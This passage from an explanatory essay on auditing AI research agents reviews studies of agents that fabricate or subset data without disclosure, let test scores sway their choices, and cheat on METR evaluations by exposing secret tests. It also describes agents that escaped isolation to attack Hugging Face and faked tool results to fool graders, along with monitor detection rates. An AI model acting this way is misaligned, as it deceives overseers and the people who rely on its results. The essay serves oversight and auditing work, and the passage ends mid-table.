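Neither system did so in its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 scored 100% in three runs and 97% in a fourth. It had not used the data as instructed in these runs, and Luo and colleagues found that it often used a subset or made up new data instead. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and made up data in another, and the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither of its papers disclosed the change, and the papers by The AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted such changes too.

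Agent Laboratory's invented data produced a score of 66%, which looks normal against a ceiling of 70%. Only the code and logs showed that the score came from the wrong data. A careful reader might become suspicious from the score alone if it were implausibly high, such as a perfect score when the best known result is 80%.

### Turning the test scores upside down

Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use a model to choose which one to develop or report. That model can see the test scores. Luo and colleagues tested whether the scores affected its choice:

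1. They took 20 projects from each system and picked five candidate experiments from each project's log. The candidate with the best training and validation results also had the best test score, and so on down to the worst.
2. They made a copy of each set with the test scores inverted, so that the best candidate now had the worst test score and the worst candidate had the best. They left the training and validation results alone.
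3. They had the system choose from each version ten times, which gave 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the inverted ones.

A system that ignored test scores would choose in the same way both times.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, inverted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
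| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate with the original scores, but chose it about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less.

This shows that test scores influence the choice, but the 49% does not mean that half of the system's papers report the wrong experiment. Real candidates rarely do worst in training and best on the test, and a researcher who saw that pattern would suspect a bug.

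The harm in an ordinary project depends largely on test set size. Suppose five candidates are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. On 10,000 test items, as in this experiment, the best score would overstate true accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. On 200 items, it would overstate it by about 3.3 points, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement.

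### The same projects with and without the record

For the audit, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 cases for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model from 2025. The researchers told it which fault to look for, gave it rules for recognising that fault, and required a yes-or-no answer with evidence.

| Fault | Detection rate, paper alone | False alarm rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
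| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inappropriate benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor was right in 51.4% of cases when it had only the paper, which is close to chance, and in 74.0% when it also had the logs and code. The logs and code helped most with leakage, where the auditor found far more faults and raised far fewer false alarms. For post-hoc selection, the auditor found twice as many faults with about the same rate of false alarms. Many false alarms about benchmarks remained, possibly because a log can show which dataset an agent chose but not whether the choice was reasonable.

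Real leakage can also be invisible in a paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer of a paper on protein interactions suspected that test data had entered the training. An expert opened the submitted code and found that it used test data to generate extra training examples, which the manuscript didn't disclose. The code also used test results to choose between models, which the AI reviewer had missed.

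The study's design may explain part of the gap between the two audits. Neither system had leaked test data on its own, so the team created those cases by changing the code to mix test data into the training set and altering the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the papers were left unchanged, they contained no evidence of the fault, and no reader could have done better than chance on those cases. The team also planted some of the cases of misused measures.

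The study also has two smaller problems. The instructions for detecting post-hoc selection, as printed in the appendix, end with a question about data leakage, so the auditor may sometimes have answered the wrong question. Luo and colleagues also report p-values below one in ten million for all four faults. Recalculating from the published accuracies gives larger values, about 0.002 for benchmarks and 0.001 for post-hoc selection, though the improvement is still unlikely to be luck.

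The study covers two systems and one invented task, and its main results don't separate what the logs contribute from what the code contributes. Its percentages could be quite different for a modern auditor and a real project, but they are good enough to work out what a signer could learn from an imperfect audit.

### What a flag is worth

Half of the cases in the audit were faulty. A signer probably faces a different share, which changes how much she can conclude from a flag. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 projects have a particular fault, and the auditor checks all 1,000 for it at the overall rates above.

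| Audit | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Flags that are right | Passed projects that are still faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper alone | 47 of 100 | 399 of 900 | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 22% | 3.3% |

The audit of the paper alone is nearly useless to the signer. A project has a 10% chance of being faulty before the audit, 10.5% after a flag and 9.6% after a pass.

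With the full record, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 3%. But more than three-quarters of the flags are wrong, because sound projects outnumber faulty ones nine to one. If half of all projects were faulty, 72% of the flags would be right, but 24% of the passed projects would be faulty.

Each project also goes through four checks, one for each fault. If their false alarms are independent, about 77% of projects with none of these faults will get at least one flag. The true figure is probably lower, since a confusing log could trigger several false alarms at once, but it can't be below the 42% false-alarm rate of the benchmark check alone.

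The signer therefore can't assume a flag is correct, but she may be able to check it quickly. The auditor had to cite evidence, such as a piece of code, and looking up one citation takes much less time than auditing a project.

### A stronger auditor

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *DiscoveryAgent* with a much newer auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They took 50 claims from the reports of each of three research systems, including their own, and altered 25 to make the results look better. The auditor then had to find the altered claims.

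They scored the auditor with F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its flags that were right. A perfect auditor scores 1. On their own system, the auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Scores with the full record were lower for the other two systems, where auditors sometimes missed evidence in the record.

An F1 of 0.965 could mean that the auditor found 96.5% of the altered claims and that 96.5% of its flags were right. It would then have wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the unaltered claims. If only 10% of claims were wrong, about three-quarters of its flags would still be right, compared with 22% for the older auditor.

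This test was easier, however, because the record still contained the original result. The auditor could often find an altered claim by comparing two numbers, as Dong's number-tracing program did. The test doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would notice a mistake that runs consistently through the record, such as 900 missing images that no later step mentions.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found one planted error in total. The other four also had the research record and an agent that could answer questions about it, and found an average of 3.5 errors each. The study is tiny, and it can't separate the benefit of the record from that of the agent. But it suggests that a signer given only the paper and the code may find very few errors in an hour.

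The record also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. A research agent had downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it, and the auditing agent traced the download to a particular round of the project. The team could then return to the state before that round and continue with tighter controls instead of discarding the whole project.

### Scores that depend on the log

A paper's main evidence is often a score, and two cases from AI model evaluation show that a score can be hard to interpret without the log.

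In the first study, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models on tau-Bench Airline, a test with 50 customer-service tasks. Some of these researchers also helped run the CRUX projects. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow the airline's policy. The usual score is the share of tasks that an agent would get right on every one of several attempts, here five.

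The team looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which better agents did relatively worse. Then they used models to read the logs and checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In some, the answer key required the agent to break the airline's policy. In others, the customer's instructions were ambiguous, or an error in the database or grading made the agent fail. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

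Almost all of that rise comes from removing tasks that agents hardly ever passed. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks passed, and 40.0% on 25 tasks equals 10. Dropping the hardest half of any test would have a similar effect, so the new score is only as good as the reasons for excluding each task. Those reasons came from the logs and seem fairly solid. A team at Amazon had separately identified 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which were on the list.

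The logs also showed differences that were not visible in the score. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored roughly the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy forbade, such as an improper refund. An airline would care about that difference, but an improper refund counts the same in the score as any other failure.

In the second case, the logs showed a problem but were not enough to determine what the score should be. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. Like Ord's half-life, this is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

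METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

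| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest at least 24 times as long. An evaluator who had only the pass marks would presumably have arrived at a figure near the highest estimate and had no reason to doubt it.

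METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Even the lowest depends on how many cheating attempts METR detected, since any it missed would count as successes. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Should journals require the record?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require full logs and code for research that AI systems conduct autonomously, and that they audit both. They also want the developers of these systems to release the same material.

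Current rules require less. *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) reports that the ACM, a large computing society, requires authors to disclose AI use in the research itself, such as in coding or analysis, and holds them responsible for the whole work. CAISc, a conference on AI-run research that Trehan and Chopra help to organise, asks for checklists on the AI's role and on where people intervened in its *Call For Papers* (2026). The checklists include "related AI use artifacts", but the call doesn't specify full logs. Agents4Science, an earlier conference of this kind, required public disclosure of AI involvement, according to its *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025). Its list of submissions, *Paper Submissions*, has a column for the result of an agent's audit of the code.

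One objection to requiring logs is the cost of reviewing them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it is expensive to have the best models read a million-token record several times, and that these models make mistakes. But they argue that finding a specific behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional test runs.

That reply works better for someone evaluating a model than for a journal, which has no test runs to cut. At the rates in Luo and colleagues' audit, checking 1,000 submissions for one fault that affects 10% of them would produce 348 flags. If an editor spent an hour on each flag, 270 of those hours would go to papers without the fault. A journal could reduce the work by auditing only the papers it intends to accept.

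False alarms may also harm authors, particularly if editors treat a flag as an accusation. A newer model won't necessarily prevent false alarms, since Dong's auditor also raised many on scientific code. Editors could send each flag to the author as a question. If an auditor suspected post-hoc selection, the author could point to the log entry showing that the agent chose its method before it saw the test scores.

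Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Logs can reveal trade secrets, and in the hospital example the tool results might include patients' records. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators restricted access.

METR's evaluation is an example of restricted access. OpenAI let METR see the model's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a journal's auditor worked under similar terms, readers would have to trust the auditor without seeing the evidence.

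A journal also has to rely on the author to supply the complete log. Someone who leaves 19 failed attempts out of a paper could leave them out of the submitted log too. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes records that distinguish what the software wrote during the run from what someone reconstructed afterwards, which would make it harder to alter the history unnoticed.

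The same paper points out that a benchmark can be biased even when the log is complete and accurate. If every X-ray from the second hospital came from its newest scanner, the log could show that the agent used all the images and tested the model only once, but not how the model performs on the hospital's older scanners.

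## Who can read a full transcript?

A log of scores can show that an agent tried 20 adaptations, but a signer probably has to consult the transcripts to find out why 900 images disappeared. Reading the transcripts from the Transect run would take her about 650 hours, so in practice a model has to read them first, and she needs some reason to trust its reading.

### From transcript to timeline

She could paste the transcript into a chatbot in pieces and ask what happened. The answer would depend on which model she used, how she worded the question and where she cut the text, and nobody could easily repeat the exercise. Pilditch and colleagues built Transect partly to fix such choices in advance and keep a record of them. It works roughly like this:

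1. The software numbers the agent's outputs in order and places everything else on the same scale, so a reviewer can see, for example, that the orchestrator launched a sub-agent just after a context compaction.
2. Simple programs extract facts that the record already contains, such as operator messages, compactions and token counts. No model is involved.
3. A model labels each output with one activity from a fixed list. For the TabPFN run there were ten research activities, such as hypothesising and debugging, plus "Other". The model read each output in full, along with up to three outputs on either side.
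4. The software stores the labels with the prompts and answers behind them, and produces a report in which each label links to its source in the transcript.

With those links, a reviewer can check a surprising result quickly. For example, only two of the orchestrator's 580 outputs in the TabPFN run had the label "hypothesising". In both, the orchestrator was planning to derive theory for a detector it had already proposed, and gave the work to a sub-agent.

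The links are less help in finding what the model overlooked. If the agent formed a hypothesis in the middle of a long debugging message, that output would have the label "debugging" and nothing would lead the reviewer to the hypothesis. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as only weak evidence that the activity didn't happen.

Transect can also divide a run into phases and write a headline and short summary for each. This built-in feature uses much less text than the labelling of the TabPFN run did. By default, the model sees at most 300 characters of each message, and some outputs get a label without a model reading them. A model then writes the summaries from a selection of these excerpts. A busy signer would probably read the summaries first, but the agreement figures cover only the labels and provide no evidence that the summaries are accurate.

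She should also check which attempts the report covers. If a task has several attempts and the user doesn't choose, Transect picks the earliest one recorded as successful, which is a poor default for someone worried about post-hoc selection.

### The same label five times

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output in the TabPFN run five times. All five labels matched for 474 of the 580 outputs (81.7%). With a second list of activities, specific to the TabPFN question, all five matched for 476. The model was least consistent about "reflecting" and "evidence interpretation", so a reviewer has reason to be careful with those labels.

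These figures measure how often the model repeats itself. If it mislabels the removal of 900 images as routine file management, it will probably do so on all five passes, and the report will show full agreement on the wrong label. If 10% of the 474 unanimous labels were wrong, there would be about 47 errors with no disagreement to reveal them. The actual error rate is unknown because nobody has compared the labels with independent labels from human experts.

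Labels from several different models would be somewhat better evidence, though different models can make the same mistakes. In the case study, the agent that did the research also ran on Opus 4.7. A model may be more likely to rate choices like its own as reasonable, but the study did not test this.

Transect's report shows a warning when average agreement across repeated passes falls below 80% or rises above 95%. Very high agreement could mean the model is going by the names of the categories and ignoring their definitions. A user can check this by replacing the names with neutral codes and running the labelling again.

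The built-in labelling also has a second check, in which a model reviews the least certain labels and a small random sample of the rest. However, this model sees the first answer, as a radiologist sees the previous report. A person checking labels can avoid this problem by reading the output and choosing a label before looking at the model's.

Transect makes a long record easier to navigate, but Pilditch and colleagues don't claim to have shown that reviewers who use it save time or miss fewer problems. It's still unclear how far a signer can rely on its labels.

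### Finding the choices that nobody mentioned

If an agent spends 40 steps debugging and changes the test data in one of them, it is more useful for a signer to know about the change than about the debugging. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find consequential choices like this one and point to the evidence. A model that scans an agent's work and flags parts of it for a person is called a monitor.

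Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, uses software projects and has three parts with 100 cases each.

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted four or five requirements from most of the program descriptions. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining description leaves open, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours of a program in ways that its existing tests don't detect. One such change would be to count an answer as correct if it is similar to the right one, when the description requires an exact match.
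- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In each session the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection, and has to describe the decision and cite one or two passages as evidence.

Sun and colleagues gave eight models the original material, and then the same material organised by a method they call EBG. For a transcript, EBG uses fixed rules rather than a model to group each request with the actions and replies that followed it.

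| Task | Original material, range across models | With EBG, range across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpecGAP: find the missing requirements (score out of 1) | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap: describe the changed behaviour (score out of 1) | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: describe the decision (score out of 1) | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: cite at least one correct passage | 34–55% of sessions | 37–61% of sessions |

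FeedbackTrace is closest to the signer's problem. Even its best monitors cited a correct passage in only 61 of 100 sessions, and their instructions stated that every session contained a decision worth raising, which is information a signer's monitor wouldn't have.

Models did worse on longer sessions. For three of the models, working from the original material, the average share with a correct passage fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest. The median session in the longest third had about 86,000 tokens. The orchestrator in the Transect run wrote about 16 times as much, and all the agents together wrote about 150 times as much. The longer sessions may have been harder for other reasons, but the trend suggests that models might do even worse on transcripts as long as Transect's.

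In a separate test, the same three models had to decide whether each of 100 sessions contained anything worth raising. Half of the sessions did.

| Monitor | Detection rate, original | False alarm rate, original | Detection rate, with EBG | False alarm rate, with EBG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

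GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly every session, so its flags carried almost no information. GLM-5.3 with EBG was the best at distinguishing sessions that should be flagged from those that shouldn't, but it missed nearly half of the sessions it should have flagged.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the monitors for the three models with EBG failed because they never received the important passage. In every FeedbackTrace failure they examined, the monitor had received the complete passages but chose something else or described the decision wrongly. Better search tools alone would not fix these failures.

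The results may understate what these models can do, because the researchers switched their reasoning off or set it to low. Two models scored the descriptions, and one was noticeably stricter than the other about FeedbackTrace. On the other hand, FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. Decisions that users miss, as they might with the missing images, could also be harder for a monitor to catch.

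Five small research tasks gave more hopeful results. Sun and colleagues built each one around a known problem and ran the coding agent Codex once as usual and once with a review procedure based on EBG. In one task, a classifier got 90 of 120 validation items right, compared with 86 for the baseline, but eight of its 80 extra training samples were altered copies of validation items. Without the review, Codex delivered this classifier and reported an improvement. With the review, it traced the samples, disclosed the leak and kept the baseline.

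In another task, Codex trained a model once with one optimisation method and 167 times with a second method, trying different settings, and then recommended the second. With the review, it still tried more settings for the second method but said that the comparison was uneven.

Because each task had only one pair of runs, this shows only that such a review can work. Codex had specific things to check, such as whether the data were properly separated and the comparison was fair. Luo and colleagues' auditor also had a named fault to look for. A signer may therefore learn more by asking a model whether any test data were used in training than by asking whether anything important happened.

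### Seventy thousand messages in six days

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, study the record at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a frank account of how the researchers read the record.

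The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read them all. So the researchers had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free.

The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The researchers checked what they could, but a single message or line of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context. They acknowledge that they had to defer substantially to the agents.

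The researchers caught some serious errors, though not always quickly. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious code change as something harmless, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

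The second opinion was not very independent because it came from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed any.

METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but it also says nobody could have done the investigation in the available time without AI. Both claims seem right, and a signer faces the same trade-off between accuracy and speed on a smaller scale.

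#### Checking that the record was complete

The researchers' best check, which did not depend on the quality of the summaries, was to pick 100 messages at random and look for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers found the transcripts for only three of them. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

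Even a perfect model-written summary of those transcripts would have missed most of what happened. OpenAI then provided a much larger set. METR traced another 100 random messages and concluded that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so METR could see only a little over 90% of the activity.

This worked because the researchers could compare the transcripts with a second record, the messages. Research projects have second records too, such as their result files. A signer could pick a few of these files at random and look in the transcript for the step that produced each one. If she can't find the step, either part of the transcript is missing or someone produced the file in another way.

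#### Transcripts that agents had altered

METR found tool results that agents had faked in more than 7% of the transcripts. The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and were looking for ways to fool it. These fakes were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no sign of more ambitious tampering but couldn't rule it out.

A model can't recognize a false tool result if the fake is good enough. The 7% figure comes from agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often research agents would do the same. But agents that expect a reviewer to read their transcripts could have an incentive to alter them. The best protection is a separate log that the agents can't write to.

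### Does the written reasoning show why an agent acted?

METR could also read the agents' raw reasoning, which explained otherwise baffling behaviour. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required, but they did not simply submit them. Their reasoning shows that they expected the grader to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, although as far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check. Many agents wrote about this belief and then put enormous effort into getting around the imagined check, so their reasoning and their actions support each other.

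Some of the reasoning was also incriminating. One agent considered deleting part of its log, wondered whether that was ethical, and noted that someone would probably detect the deletion. Such an admission is fairly strong evidence, because an agent trying to look innocent would have left it out. Innocent explanations and silence are weaker evidence. METR's searches for deception of humans found only a few examples, mostly involving Hugging Face and other targets of the hacking, and METR says that stronger examples could exist.

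Even candid reasoning can be ambiguous. One agent thought about keeping a method to itself to avoid a "service patch", and METR could not tell whether the phrase meant a software fix or human intervention more generally. Another agent wrote that a different technique would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that this meant less suspicious to a program that blocks suspicious content, not to people.

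Pilditch and colleagues found little scientific thinking in the TabPFN run, and one possible explanation they give is that reasoning was missing from the transcript. Where a transcript contains only summaries of the reasoning, Transect's built-in labelling uses those, so a signer would be relying on one model's label for a summary of another model's reasoning.

None of this directly tests whether the agent's written reasons are its real ones. One way to test that is to change something that may have influenced the agent and see whether its behaviour changes, as Luo and colleagues did when they inverted the test scores.

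A signer often doesn't need to know the agent's motive. Dropping 900 difficult images inflates the accuracy whether the agent did it to save time or to get a better result. With post-hoc selection, the main question is whether the agent saw the test scores before it chose, which the order of the tool calls usually shows. Motive matters more when the signer has found one bad decision and needs to decide how much of the agent's other work to trust.

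### Signing on a model's summary

Someone who signs after reading only a model's summary can honestly certify that a model read the record and reported no serious problem. A radiologist couldn't sign a technologist's reading on that basis. The signature would be worth more if someone had measured how often that model misses problems in similar records. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest it could miss many.

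A reviewer can make a stronger statement if she says which model read which files, what she asked it to look for, and what she checked against the source herself. Several kinds of check seem worth making, because they reveal different faults.

- **Random passages.** She picks some steps or files before she reads the summary, notes anything in them that could affect the conclusion, and then looks for it in the summary. This can reveal omissions. She should do it first, since automation bias could make her less likely to notice what the model left out.
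- **Key claims.** She opens the source of each statement that the conclusion depends on and reads the tool results as well as the agent's comments on them. This can catch invented details and the kind of charitable description that METR found.
- **Totals.** She compares the number of images that the second hospital supplied with the number that the test program loaded, and the number of experiments in the logs with the number in the paper. In the hospital example, the first comparison would reveal the 900 missing images within minutes.
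- **Outside records.** She compares parts of the transcript with something the agents could not edit, such as the provider's usage records. METR did something similar when it checked its reconstructed timeline against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls.
- **Planted faults.** She asks a colleague to add a few bad decisions to a copy of the record, and has the same model summarise it with the same instructions. If the model doesn't mention that an agent dropped images in the copy, she can't take its silence about missing data in the original as reassurance.

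## What does a sample of steps catch?

Suppose the hospital researcher has an afternoon to read her agents' transcripts, and her project is the size of the Transect run. The orchestrator in that run took 580 steps, and reading its text takes a little over seven minutes per step. In about three and a half hours, she could read 29 steps, or 5%. She has to decide which 29 to read and what she can conclude from them.

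A sample can give her quite a good estimate of how often the steps are faulty, which she could use to judge how careful the agents were in general. But it can be almost useless for finding the one fault that overturns the conclusion, such as the step that dropped 900 images.

### Twenty-nine steps out of 580

If she picks the 29 steps at random, and the decisive error is in a single step and leaves no trace in the others, her chance of reading that step is 29 in 580, or 5%. To raise the chance to 95%, she would have to read 551 of the 580 steps.

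Most errors probably leave traces in more than one step. One step contains the command that removed the images, but a sub-agent may also mention the removal in its report, a later program may print a smaller image count, and the size of the test set may appear in a draft. Suppose 12 of the 580 steps contain a trace. Each has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all 12 do is roughly 0.95¹², or 54%. She has about a 46% chance of reading at least one. For a 95% chance, she would need to read about 127 steps, which would take two full days.

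It matters that her 29 steps come from all over the record. If the 12 traces are in consecutive steps and she reads one block of 29 consecutive steps, the chance that her block includes any of them is only about 7%. A block is easier to follow than isolated steps, though, so several short stretches from different parts of the project would be a reasonable compromise.

### What a clean sample allows

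Even if none of the 29 steps contains a fault, she can't conclude that the agents hardly ever make mistakes, because the sample supports only a much weaker claim.

Let *p* be the share of steps that are faulty. A random step is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so all 29 are sound with probability (1 − *p*)²⁹. She can reasonably rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean sample very unlikely, say less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁹ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 9.8%, so almost one step in ten could be faulty even if the sample is clean.

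The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. For a clean sample of *n* steps, the equation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The shortcut gives 10.3% for 29 clean steps, which is slightly too high, and 1% for 300.

An upper limit of 10% is not very reassuring, because even a silent error rate of 0.2% per step gives a 580-step project a 69% chance of containing at least one such error, as calculated earlier. At that rate, a sample of 29 steps would be clean 94% of the time. The researcher can't tell from her clean sample whether the rate is zero, 0.2% or nearly 10%.

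The precision of an estimate depends mostly on how many steps the reviewer reads, while the chance of catching a single error depends on what share of the record she reads.

| Steps in the record | Steps read at random | Highest fault rate that a clean sample allows | Chance of reading a single decisive error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 580 | 29 | about 10% | 5% |
| 5,800 | 29 | about 10% | 0.5% |
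| 5,800 | 290 | about 1% | 5% |
| 580,000 | 290 | about 1% | 0.05% |

Random sampling is therefore more useful to an institution than to the person who signs one paper. A laboratory that reads 29 steps from each of 100 projects and finds no faults can conclude that its agents' average fault rate is probably below about 0.1%. But if one of those projects contains a single decisive error, the chance that the laboratory read that step is still only 5%.

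Reading a fixed share also becomes impossible as records grow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, in which about 10,000 agents generated 130 billion tokens. One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all, and about 200 years to read a 5% sample.

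### Reading the error without recognising it

So far we have assumed that the researcher recognises every fault she reads. The radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla and missed it suggest that she won't, and a sampled step is harder to judge than a scan because it lacks context. The record of the step that dropped the images might show only that the agent removed 900 files with missing labels. That looks like tidying up unless she knows that the files belonged to the test set and that the unlabelled cases could be the hard ones. She has to read the surrounding steps to find that out, so reviewing 29 steps will probably take longer than an afternoon.

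If she recognises 75% of the faults she reads, her chance of catching the single error falls from 5% to just under 4%. With 12 traces, it falls from 46% to about 37% if each trace gives her a fresh chance to notice. It falls to about 35% if she misses errors because she doesn't understand why they matter, since further traces won't help. The highest fault rate consistent with a clean sample rises from 10% to 13%.

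False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. If she wrongly objects to one sound step in 20, she will raise one or two objections in a sample of 29 even if the project has no faults. She would need to follow up each objection before counting it.

The 75% is made up, but she could measure her rate by having a colleague plant faults in a copy of the record. If she finds 15 out of 20, her rate is probably between 51% and 91%, which is still better than a guess. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report a similar figure, the share of planted flaws that get past the monitors and human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration already projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays to see how often the screeners notice them. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because people behave differently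 when they suspect a test.

Apollo Research has planted flaws in agents' records to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report, nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who read what the monitors pass on to them.

### Four ways to choose what to read

Random sampling can find kinds of errors that nobody thought to look for, because it doesn't depend on a theory of where the errors are. But most of the 29 steps will be routine.

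Sampling steps is also a poor way to detect post-hoc selection. If the agent tried 20 adaptations of the pneumonia model, each in its own step, a random 5% sample of the record has about a 74% chance of including at most one of them. Finding one attempt in a 5% sample is consistent with a total of anywhere from one to about 100. Counting the runs in the execution log is quicker and gives the actual number.

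She can do better by reading risky steps more often. Suppose 116 of the 580 steps, or 20%, are risky because they involve the data, the measure of success or the choice of which result to report. If she reads 23 of those and six of the other 464, she has a 20% chance of reading any given risky step and a 1.3% chance of reading any other. If the decisive error has an 80% chance of being in a risky step, her chance of reading it is 16%, about three times what it would be with random sampling.

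The gain depends on whether she judges the risk correctly. If the risky group is no more likely to contain the error than its size suggests, the chance is 5% again, and if it is only half as likely, the chance is 3%. The dummy rewards in the Dreamer project were in ordinary-looking code that she might not have put in the risky group.

Weighting also complicates the estimate. Suppose she finds two faults among the 23 risky steps and none among the other six. Two in 23 suggests about ten faulty steps among the project's 116 risky steps. If the rest are sound, the fault rate for the whole project is 1.7%, not the 7% she would get by dividing two by 29. But six clean steps are very weak evidence that the rest are sound, because they are consistent with a fault rate of almost 40% among those steps.

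A third option is to read every decision point. Suppose she has a list of 40, and there is an 80% chance that the decisive error is on it. If she recognises the error 75% of the time, her chance of catching it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Reading the 40 steps would take about five hours, the same as reading 40 random steps, which would give her a 5% chance of catching the error.

Almost all of that large difference comes from the assumed quality of the list. An agent's own list might not mention the 900 images. A separate model could write the list instead, but the best monitors in the study by Sun and colleagues cited a correct passage in only 61% of sessions. With 61% in place of 80%, her chance of catching the error falls to 46%.

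Even a complete list of the agent's decisions leaves out errors that involve no choice, such as a bug in the code that computes the accuracy. But reading the decisions together and in order can reveal post-hoc selection, because a reviewer would see that the agent kept returning to the same test images.

The last option is to read only what a monitor flags. If the monitor flags 30 steps, with a 50% chance that the decisive error is among them, the researcher has a 38% chance of catching it. She reads only steps that at least look suspicious. But what she sees depends on what the monitor looks for, and if it flags more steps than she can read, she has to sample from the flags.

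| Method | Steps read | Chance that the error is among them | Chance that she catches it | What it tends to miss |
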